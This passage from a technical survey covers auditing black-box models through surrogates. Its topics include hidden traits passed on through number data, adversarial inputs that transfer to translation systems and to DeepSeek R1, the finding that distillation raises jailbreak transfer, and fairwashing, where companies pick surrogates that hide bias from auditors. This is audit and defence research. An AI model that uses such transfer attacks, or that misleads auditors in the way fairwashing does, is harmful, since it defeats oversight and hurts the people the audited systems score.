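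The auditor has to find a trait without knowing what it is, and the surrogate may show it only under certain conditions. Nief and colleagues trained one set of surrogates on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". The surrogates named a wolf in 97.9% of their answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. Auditors should therefore test a surrogate with the system prompt used to train it.

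Sampled answers can also miss a trait that the surrogate already has. In one of Feng's runs, the surrogate almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it assigned to "cat" was rising steadily. The auditor can easily read these probabilities because they have full access to the surrogate.

Even a visible trait can differ from the original's:

- It may be a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that surrogates often gain traits similar to the original's, and that the differences between similar traits emerge later in training.
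- It may have the right topic but the wrong attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained surrogates on numbers from an original that *hated* cats. They named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as the surrogates of a cat-lover. For the colour crimson, though, the attitude mostly did pass on.
- It may be reversed. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), the researchers fixed nearly all the numbers in advance and let the originals choose only details such as the spacing and when to stop. Surrogates of a raven-loving original then leaned towards snails, compared with surrogates of a snail-loving one.

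Researchers have begun to build tools for finding unknown traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) trains several surrogates from one base, each on a different dataset from the same original. It then looks for directions in which all their weights moved by a similar amount. For each direction it calculates

inconsistency = (variance of the movements) / (average movement)²

A hidden trait affects everything the original writes, so its direction should have a low score. Ordinary skills should score higher, because some datasets require them more than others.

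Another method needs no surrogate. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes the base model best at predicting the original's answers. When those answers were number lists from an original that loved a particular animal, the prompt they recovered named that animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method sometimes worked even when a surrogate trained on the same data showed no preference. For number lists, the method used the weights of the original's base model, which an auditor of a closed system won't have.

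Most of these tests involve a favourite animal or colour, which a single word can describe. A chatbot's habit of steering anxious borrowers towards expensive loans would be harder to recognise. For any trait that turns up, the auditor needs a control surrogate trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts. If the surrogate favours one bank's loans and the control doesn't, the auditor should then ask the original model about that bank and check for hostility as well as favouritism.

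## Do misleading inputs found on a surrogate also fool the original?

Instead of asking the original general questions about a suspected flaw, an auditor can give both models an input that made the surrogate fail. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an *adversarial example* as an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. It doesn't have to look like an ordinary input, and it doesn't have to succeed, so researchers can measure how often such inputs fool a model. If an input causes the same error in the surrogate and the original, the error has transferred:

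transfer rate = (inputs that cause the error in both models) / (inputs that cause it in the surrogate)

Transfer is direct evidence of a shared flaw because the original has also made the mistake. If moving an applicant from college A to college B raises the interest rate in both models, the auditor can cite the output of the lender's model without assuming that the surrogate is faithful to it. Transfer doesn't prove that both models erred for the same reason, or that the surrogate inherited the error.

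*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) works through the ideal case, where two networks give the same output on every input but their hidden layers differ by an invertible matrix Q, as in the linear networks described earlier. Every error transfers because the outputs also match on edited inputs. But the same edit to the hidden layer can affect the two networks differently. If the first network's output weights are w, adding δ to both hidden layers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If the layer has 512 values, Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging edit for the first network, the effect on the second is about 3.5% as large on average, and equally likely to be in the same or the opposite direction.

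Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Photo edits found using some of the networks worked about as often, or slightly less often, on the others. Edits to hidden layers mostly failed to transfer. An auditor should therefore search a surrogate for misleading inputs rather than for weaknesses in its hidden layers. But none of the ten networks was trained to imitate another, so high transfer doesn't show that one model was trained to imitate the other.

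### Early tests with hard labels

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the first practical demonstration of transfer to a commercial system that the researchers could only query. They uploaded handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them. MetaMind did not reveal the classifier's design and returned only hard labels. The classifier correctly labelled 94.97% of the digits that MetaMind held back for testing.

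One surrogate started from 150 test images and the other from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. In both cases they added altered copies of the images and had MetaMind's classifier label them.

| Starting images | Surrogate's accuracy | Misleading images that MetaMind got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 150 test images | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Even a fairly inaccurate surrogate could find inputs that fooled the original. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its misleading inputs transfer, because the least accurate of their three traffic-sign surrogates did at least as well as the other two. In their figures for nine digit surrogates with different designs, however, accuracy and transfer have a correlation of 0.88. When the original is usually right, a more accurate surrogate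 also tends to be a closer copy.

The 84.24% is the share of *all* the edited images that MetaMind got wrong, including any that the surrogate got right and any on which the two models made different mistakes, so it is not a transfer rate as defined above. The edits were also large, changing pixels by up to 30% of the range from black to white. Without a reference model, we can't tell how many of the errors depended on imitation.

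### Translation systems

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, did include a reference model. They used Google, Bing and Systran to translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German, and trained a surrogate for each system. They could see only the translated text, not the probabilities.

The surrogates translated almost as well as the originals, scoring within 0.6 BLEU points of them against human translations. They also matched the originals closely, scoring 65.6 to 69.0 BLEU against their originals' translations. For comparison, two models trained on the same data with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other, though on a different test.

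Wallace and colleagues then searched the surrogates for two kinds of error. In the first, small edits to a sentence made the surrogate translate a chosen word as its opposite. They barred edits that inserted the opposite word or a synonym of it, since the translation could then be correct. In the second, the surrogate translated nonsense as a fluent threat or insult. The search succeeded on 77% to 91% of the 200 starting sentences. The table gives the share of those successes that also worked on the original.

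| Original | BLEU between surrogate and original | Opposite meaning | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

For Systran, the search found opposite-meaning errors for 154 sentences, and about 35 of them transferred to the original. An auditor who reported all 154 without checking them on the original would have been wrong about 119 or so. Overall fidelity also predicted transfer poorly. Systran's surrogate matched its original best, but it had the highest transfer rate for one kind of error and the lowest for the other.

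The errors that did transfer could be serious. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's system give the temperature as 22°C.

#### How much of the transfer came from imitation

The reference model was trained on human translations of the same 4.5 million sentences. Errors found on it transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which Wallace and colleagues describe as about half the surrogate's rate. They don't say which kind of error they tested, but "about half" fits the surrogate's 17.5% for nonsense better than its 22.0% for opposite meanings. If they tested nonsense, imitation accounts for roughly half of the surrogate's transfer rate.

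The difference was larger in a test on models the researchers trained themselves. Nonsense errors transferred from a surrogate to its original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

They also tested a defence in which the original sometimes gives a different but still reasonable translation, chosen to disrupt the surrogate's training. As the defence grew stronger, BLEU between surrogate and original fell from 69.7 to 53.5, and the transfer rate from 38% to 27%. Fidelity therefore seems to affect transfer when the original and the kind of error stay the same. A company that uses such a defence against copying would also make its system harder to audit.

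#### Errors that affect any sentence

Some errors didn't depend on a particular sentence. Wallace and colleagues used Bing's surrogate to find a phrase that could make a translation stop early. When they inserted it into 100 test sentences, Bing left out the phrase and everything after it 76 times.

Another search found a word that disrupted Systran's translations when repeated seven times at the end of a sentence. The new translations had a BLEU score of 5.46 against the old ones, compared with about 60 when the researchers added random word pieces instead. They needed this control because any strange addition might disrupt a translation a little.

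Errors like these are especially useful to an auditor because a single mistranslated sentence may be a fluke, but the auditor can test a phrase on as many new sentences as the query budget allows.

### Why models share errors without imitation

Misleading inputs can transfer at very high rates between models that never imitated each other. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distilled a surrogate from two image classifiers and used it to build misleading images for a third, GoogLeNet, which the surrogate had not imitated. About 95% of the images from the strongest attack fooled GoogLeNet. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, who built images to fool four classifiers at once. A fifth classifier, which they had not used to build the images, classified at most 6% of them correctly.

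*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such models share errors because they learn the same predictive but fragile features. Let y be the right answer for input x, coded as 1 or −1. A feature f is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive after the worst small edit to every input. Many useful features are not robust.

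Suppose applicants who ask for $9,970 repay more often than those who ask for $10,000, perhaps because they have worked out exactly what they need. Two lenders with similar records could both learn to favour unrounded amounts. The same $30 edit would then raise an applicant's score with both lenders, although neither copied the other.

To test whether photos contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues edited each training photo slightly so that a standard classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the photo with that answer. A person might see an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on these photos and tested it on unedited, correctly labelled ones.

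| Training photos | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited, with a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Edited, with the same wrong label for every photo of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could have come from robust features that the edits also changed slightly. Robust features can't explain the accuracy in the last row, where they consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier must have learned from fragile features that also help to classify ordinary photos.

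The researchers then trained five network designs on photos of the last kind, edited to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. The designs that learned most from these photos were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's misleading images. We would expect this if transfer comes from shared fragile features, although five designs are a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that fragile features explain every error. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built misleading images designed to fool one network but not others, and found that a classifier trained on them didn't learn to recognise ordinary photos. A search on a surrogate may likewise find quirks that the original doesn't share.

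### Errors that pass only to surrogates

The errors that best justify training a surrogate are those that the original shares with its imitators but not with other models. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call the inputs that cause them *conferrable*. For a given input and wrong answer,

conferrability = (share of surrogates that give the wrong answer) × (1 − share of reference models that give it)

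An input that fools 9 of 10 surrogates and 2 of 10 reference models scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An input that fools every model scores 0, even though the original has the flaw.

Lukas and colleagues wanted to help a model's owner recognise stolen copies. They searched for conferrable inputs using full access to the original, along with 18 surrogates and 18 reference models they had trained. They then tested them on new CIFAR-10 models.

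| Size of edits | Surrogates fooled | Reference models fooled | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| Largest | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

Larger edits fooled more surrogates, but they fooled many more reference models too. An auditor who wants errors specific to the original should therefore keep the edits small. The scores were nearly perfect on the models used in the search, so an auditor should calculate them on models left out of the search.

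The owner tests for a copy by showing the suspect model 100 of these images and counting how often it gives the original's wrong answers. Lukas and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 1.0 for this test, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard, an earlier method. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate repeats more of the original's wrong answers than a randomly chosen reference model, so 0.5 is chance. IPGuard's images fooled 17.6% of surrogates and 16.3% of reference models, a difference too small to identify copies reliably.

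Even when the ROC AUC over 100 images is 1.0, a single image can't reliably separate surrogates from reference models. With fairly small edits, reference models gave the original's wrong answer more than half the time, and surrogates gave it about 30 percentage points more often. Reference models gave it so often partly because it was often the most natural mistake, such as "dog" for a cat.

#### When the shared errors disappear

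The test failed on surrogates trained to resist misleading images, a method called adversarial training. They gave the original's wrong answers only 15% of the time, but were right on 89.75% of ordinary photos, about the same as the original's 89.30%. An auditor who trained a surrogate this way could end up with one that is as accurate as the original but lacks the flaws they were looking for.

Transfer also failed in one case where the surrogate started from a network pretrained on other photos and then learned from CIFAR-10 images with the original's labels. This surrogate was more than 80% accurate after one pass through the data. Lukas and colleagues suggest that it may have needed so little further training that it didn't pick up the original's peculiar errors. Pretrained networks save an auditor time and queries, but it is worth checking whether misleading inputs found on them also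 fool the original.

Training on some correct labels also weakened the match, although the test still worked when half the labels were correct. This is another reason to leave the correct answers out when training a surrogate for an audit.

#### Searching in the other direction

These experiments, like those of Ojha and colleagues, measure what fraction of the original's errors the surrogates repeat. An auditor has to start with the surrogate's errors and needs to know what fraction of them the original shares, which can be a very different number.

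Suppose the original errs on 100 of the inputs tested, and the surrogate repeats 85 of those errors but also errs on 315 other inputs. The surrogate then reproduces 85% of the original's errors, but only 85 of the surrogate's 400 errors, or 21%, also occur in the original.

### Ordinary errors in language models

Language models also make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Dividing it by the surrogate's error rate gives the transfer rate:

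transfer rate = pₒ + ρ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)(1 − pₛ) / pₛ)

Here pₒ and pₛ are the original's and the surrogate's error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both models err on 10% of false claims, the second model would share 42% of the first model's errors when they are from the same family and 33% when they are not, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. An auditor could therefore confirm a third of a surrogate's errors on the original even if the two models came from different companies and neither had been trained to imitate the other.

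The transfer rate also can't exceed pₒ/pₛ, because the models can't share more errors than the original makes. If the surrogate errs on 20% of claims and the original on 5%, at most a quarter of the surrogate's errors can transfer.

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on one leaderboard with 71 models, where chance would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

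Later results show even more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a Colombian law test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster.

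If more accurate models share more errors, then as models improve, an error shared by the surrogate and the original will become weaker evidence that the surrogate imitates the original, but it will remain equally good evidence that the original has the flaw.

#### Transfer from surrogates and stand-ins

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that distilling one language model on another's harmless answers made their representations more similar and made shared safety failures more common.

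We can calculate how often ordinary errors transfer from the two chemistry surrogates of Kimi K3 described earlier. Kimi K3 failed on about 48% of the reactions that the smaller surrogate got wrong, and 72% of those that the larger one got wrong. It failed on 43% of all the reactions, so testing it on the smaller surrogate's failures would find errors only slightly more often than testing it on random reactions.

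The larger surrogate's failures predicted the original's much better, although some of the shared failures may be on reactions that are hard for any model. An auditor using this surrogate would find that most of its failures also occur in the original but, as noted earlier, would miss most of the original's failures.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) followed the steps of an audit more closely, although its surrogate had not been trained to imitate the model being tested. To find errors in DeepSeek R1, a slow and expensive reasoning model, the researchers searched DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same lineage. They took 1,618 maths questions that V3 had answered correctly and had another language model add distracting text to them.

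| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| V3 got the edited question wrong | 574 |
| R1 also got it wrong | 114 |
| The edit had kept the question's meaning | About 68 |
| R1's answer disagreed with a human solution | About 55 |

The apparent transfer rate was 20%, but human checks rejected about half of these errors, mostly because the edit had changed the question and a different answer might have been correct. Only about one in ten of the 574 candidates was a confirmed error in R1. An auditor therefore needs to check that an edited input still has the same right answer, even when both models appear to fail on it.

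Rajeev and colleagues also chose three short additions that could go with any maths question, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. They tested these on 225 questions, using both R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a surrogate trained on R1's outputs. At least one of the additions led R1 to a wrong answer on 4.5% of the questions, three times its usual error rate. For the surrogate, the figure was 8.0%, or 2.8 times its usual rate.

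The overall increases in error rate were similar, but some additions affected the two models differently. One increased the surrogate's error rate by 24% but had no measurable effect on R1. If an auditor had found that addition on the surrogate, testing it on R1 would have shown that the flaw did not transfer.

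## Can a readable surrogate show what a scoring system relies on?

An auditor who can read the surrogate can see directly how each feature changes the score, without searching for inputs that make the surrogate fail. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare, the method behind their Lending Club audit, to work this way. The method needs only a file with each person's features, the original model's score, and what later happened to that person.

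### Distill-and-Compare

The method trains two *additive* models. For an applicant with features x₁, x₂ and so on, an additive model predicts

h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the prediction at each of its values. The curves can be nonlinear, and the model can also include terms for pairs of features. An auditor can compare two additive models by subtracting one model's curve for each feature from the other's, but there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

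The audit has four steps:

1. Convert the original's scores to the scale of the outcomes. That scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the Chicago Police data, for example, actual risk hardly rose with the score up to about 350 and then climbed steeply. Without this step, two curves could differ only because the scales do.
2. Train the surrogate on the converted scores.
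3. Train a reference model of the same type, on the same people and features, to predict the real outcomes.
4. Subtract the reference model's curve r from the surrogate's curve h for each feature, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference:

(h − r) ± 1.96 √(Var(h) + Var(r) − 2 Cov(h, r))

The variances and the covariance come from retraining both models on many random splits of the data. The interval applies to one feature value at a time, so an auditor who checks hundreds of values should expect a few false alarms.

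Suppose an auditor gets these curves for a lender. Positive numbers mean a higher risk of default.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | +0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reference model | +0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Difference | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

If the standard errors are 0.03 for the surrogate and 0.08 for the reference model, with no covariance, each interval extends 0.17 on either side of the difference. The income differences could be noise, but the college differences probably aren't. With h₀ at −2.2 in both models, the surrogate gives a middle-income graduate of college B a 12.5% chance of default, and the reference model gives 10.4%. The auditor now suspects that the lender overestimates the risk of college B's graduates, and can test this.

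The comparison can't reveal a flaw that is also in the outcome data. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will rate that group as riskier, and so will the original. The two curves would then agree. Auditors should therefore look at the surrogate's curves as well as the differences between the two sets.

### Results on four scoring systems

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a formula other researchers had proposed to predict whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The surrogate, trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features no weight. This was an easy test because the formula, like the surrogate,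 is additive.

The second was a Chicago Police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The surrogate relied on those eight and gave almost no weight to the others, which included race and sex. The reference model did use the others, so they helped predict shootings. The surrogate had apparently learned which features the police score used, not just which ones were predictive.

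They then audited COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data came from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request by the news organisation ProPublica. The surrogate and the reference model agreed on the effect of previous offences, but differed on three other features:

- **Age.** The surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest. The models also disagreed about people over 70.
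- **Race.** The surrogate rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes justified.
- **Sex.** The surrogate overestimated women's risk and underestimated men's.

Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20 and only 0.5% were over 70, so the evidence on age is thin.

For Lending Club, both models treated a mortgage as a greater risk for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later ones, but the effect was much smaller in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model.

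The surrogates differed greatly in fidelity. The table gives the root-mean-square error for three kinds of surrogate.

| System | Range of scores | Linear | Additive, with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The additive surrogate's typical error was about 3% of the score range for Chicago, 7% for Lending Club and 22% for COMPAS, so the audit with the most striking findings had the least faithful surrogate. A random forest, which is more flexible but hard to read, did no better on COMPAS. The amount of training data also made little difference. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1.

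### Features missing from the file

COMPAS may have been hard to copy because it uses information that ProPublica's file lacks. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose a score depends on whether a defendant has a job, which also helps to predict reoffending, but the file doesn't record employment. The surrogate will mispredict some people's scores, and the reference model will tend to mispredict the same people's outcomes. A positive correlation between the two models' errors therefore suggests that the file lacks information the score uses.

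| System | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Weapon formula | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows clear evidence of a missing feature. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) support this result in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They explain that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

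The test detects only missing features that predict the outcome, which is a serious gap for audits. Suppose a lender still favours applicants from the partner website that has stopped screening them, and the file doesn't record the website. The surrogate will predict the lender's scores poorly, but the reference model will be no less accurate, because the website no longer predicts repayment. The errors won't be correlated, so the test will miss the kind of spurious feature an auditor is looking for, although the surrogate's low fidelity would still be a warning.

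Missing features can also distort the curves of the features that remain, which is why Rudin and colleagues object to fitting additive models to ProPublica's data. If age is correlated with answers about work that are missing from the data, the age curve will include part of the effect of those answers.

They instead estimated the effect of age from the lowest score at each age. If every other input can only raise the score, this minimum should reflect age alone, provided that the data include someone of that age with no other risk factors. By this method, the COMPAS score falls by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. The youngest defendants therefore get the most points for age, whereas Tan and colleagues' surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk.

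The two reconstructions also suggest different conclusions about race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They say ProPublica found a racial effect because it wrongly assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. Tan and colleagues' surrogate wasn't limited to a straight line and still showed a racial effect, but the missing questionnaire answers could explain it. Rudin and colleagues' method also relies on assumptions that they can't fully check. Outsiders can't settle the question without the formula or the ability to query COMPAS.

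### Correlated features

Even with a complete file, a curve may not show which feature the original model uses. The earlier example with income and the website was an extreme case, but strong, imperfect correlations also make it unclear how to divide the weight between features.

Curves can also mislead when the surrogate is perfectly faithful. Suppose a lender ignores race but adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for applicants from one district, where 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live. If the file records both race and district, the surrogate can copy the lender exactly with a flat curve for race. If the file leaves out the district, the best-fitting curve for race has a gap of 0.24 between Black and white applicants (0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2)), even though the lender is the same.

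A gap in the race curve therefore doesn't prove that the original uses race, and a flat curve doesn't prove that it treats racial groups equally. Tan and colleagues include race and sex among the surrogate's features even though the original may not use them. They suggest the curves can then show both whether the original uses those features and whether it is biased. But with the district in the file, the race curve would be flat even though Black applicants' scores are 0.24 worse on average. Auditors should report each group's average score alongside the curves.

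### Different trees from the same original

A short decision tree may be easier to read than a set of curves, but it is less stable. The usual algorithm picks the best first question, then the best next question in each branch, and never revises a choice. If two first questions are almost equally good, a slightly different sample can change the first question and everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that an auditor's understanding of the original model may then depend more on the sample than on the model. They therefore generate more inputs at each question until a new sample would probably lead to the same choice.

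*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends this idea to other kinds of readable surrogate. The method trains many candidate surrogates and groups them by structure, which for trees means the feature used at each question. It then calculates the probability that a new sample would favour a different structure. If this is above 5%, the method generates more inputs, labels them with the original model's answers, and tries again.

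For a single rival, the number of inputs needed is

n > 2z²σ² / d²

where d is the average difference in loss between the rival and the best candidate, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across inputs, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.01, the auditor needs about 13,500 inputs. If d is 0.001, the auditor needs about 1.35 million.

The researchers tested the method on a random forest that classified breast lumps from mammograms. They distilled the forest 100 times into trees with at most three levels of questions. With 1,000 generated cases per run, the most common structure appeared in only 44 runs. In at least 27 runs, the first question was about the lump's margin instead of its shape. When the method could use up to 100,000 cases, all 100 runs gave the same structure. On another breast cancer dataset, the share of runs with the most common structure rose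 from 11% to 94%, but the method gave no clear benefit there for trees with seven levels.

A reproducible tree can still be a poor copy of the original model, because all the candidates may be poor and one may be consistently slightly better than the rest. Choosing only that tree can also hide useful information, since another tree with nearly the same loss describes the original nearly as well. An auditor who can query the original should keep both trees and test the inputs on which they disagree. An auditor who has only a file of past decisions can't label the extra inputs that the method requires, but can still train trees on random parts of the file to see how much the trees vary.

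### Longer surrogates and recent audits

Auditors can often raise fidelity by making the surrogate longer, but that makes it harder to read. In the audit of stroke models described earlier, Liu and Yang compared GPT-6 Astra's formulas with additive surrogates that an analyst had fitted. The analyst's surrogates had 42 terms and reproduced 95.9% of the variation in the original models' scores. GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, too many for any clinician to take in at a glance, and reproduced less than two percentage points more of the variation.

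The audit also shows that many patterns in a faithful surrogate are unimportant. On the models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra reported problems in 21 of 24 runs, but the first problem it listed passed Liu and Yang's check in only 6 runs. The first problem was much more useful on the models with planted flaws, where it was the planted flaw in all but one of the runs that found the flaw.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' features and their outcomes in the eight unaltered models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. So a surrogate can faithfully reproduce noise that the original learned. This noise isn't a medical discovery, but it may still be a flaw in the original if it changes patients' predictions.

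Liu and Yang also wrote a script that queried the models directly for the three kinds of planted flaw, and it found all 24. An auditor who already knows what kind of flaw to look for may not need a surrogate.

Researchers have also begun to use readable surrogates to study language models. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes prompting language models about many simulated patients and fitting a simpler model to the answers. This method revealed biases and inaccuracies in the language models.

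### Fairwashing

A company may give the auditor a readable surrogate to explain its model. If many surrogates are about equally faithful, the company can choose one that makes the original look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice "fairwashing" and built an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easily a company could do it.

LaundryML searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low value of

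(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the original model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β makes the search favour surrogates that look fairer, even if they are less faithful. Aïvodji and colleagues ran 12 searches on each of two datasets and kept 50 rule lists from each search. From the lists whose unfairness was at most half the original model's, they picked the most faithful.

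| Prediction | Groups | Original's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

They also used an auditing tool to rank the features by importance. Sex ranked second in the original income model and last in its surrogate. For the reoffending model, race fell from fifth in the original to thirteenth in the surrogate. An auditor who examined only the surrogates would have seen little sign of a problem.

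A high-fidelity surrogate can still hide a large gap in approval rates, because changing a few decisions can close the gap. Suppose a lender approves 30% of men and 17% of women, and equal numbers of men and women apply. A surrogate that copies the lender's decisions but approves another 13% of the women who apply has no gap, yet it agrees with the lender on 93.5% of applicants. If women were only a fifth of applicants, agreement would be 97.4%.

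*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with more datasets, models and definitions of fairness. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness still had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card defaults. The credit card figure is less impressive because the original models had gaps of only 2 or 3 points. Fidelity was only slightly lower than for surrogates trained without the fairness constraint.

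The 2019 paper found slightly lower fidelity on people outside the group used to build the surrogate, which might have helped auditors detect the deception. In the 2021 experiments, however, fidelity was similar on new people and even on other models trained for the same task.

### Detecting fairwashing

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking fidelity separately for each group. In the lending example, the surrogate approves 13 of the 83 women the lender refused (15.7%), but none of the refused men. The paper's detector, FRAUD-Detect, uses KL divergence to compare the two groups' rates of each kind of agreement and disagreement, and flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

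A smaller gap isn't proof of cheating. Suppose an honest surrogate approves a share T of the people the original approves and a share F of those it refuses, and these shares are the same for both groups. Then

surrogate's gap = original's gap × (T − F)

Suppose that, in both groups, a surrogate gives a positive decision in 90% of the cases where the original does and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. A 13-point gap between the groups' positive rates in the original then shrinks to 10.4 points in the surrogate. Ordinary copying errors can therefore make the original look fairer than it is, even to an auditor who trains an honest surrogate and measures unfairness on it.

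FRAUD-Detect worked best on the COMPAS data. There, halving the apparent gap of a decision tree distilled from a random forest quadrupled the divergence. On the bank marketing data, the divergence was nearly the same for slight and strong fairwashing. For trees distilled from AdaBoost models, it averaged 0.035 with slight fairwashing and 0.034 with strong.

A company that knows about the detector can also search for surrogates that stay below its threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on an AdaBoost model trained on the COMPAS data, which had a gap of 21.4 points. They found a highly faithful surrogate with no gap that passed at a threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap such a surrogate could show to 10.7 points. But surrogates with only slight fairwashing had an average detector score of about 0.10 on this model, so the stricter threshold would flag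 many of those too.

The detector is most useful for judging whether the company's explanation is misleading. The auditor doesn't need a surrogate to find out whether the original has the gap, because FRAUD-Detect requires the original's decisions and each person's group, and the auditor can calculate the gap directly from those. In the lending example, the lender approves 30% of men and 17% of women, whichever surrogate it supplies. The auditor can then train several surrogates independently of the company to investigate which features produce the gap, and report how much their explanations differ.

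## How are surrogates used to audit language models?

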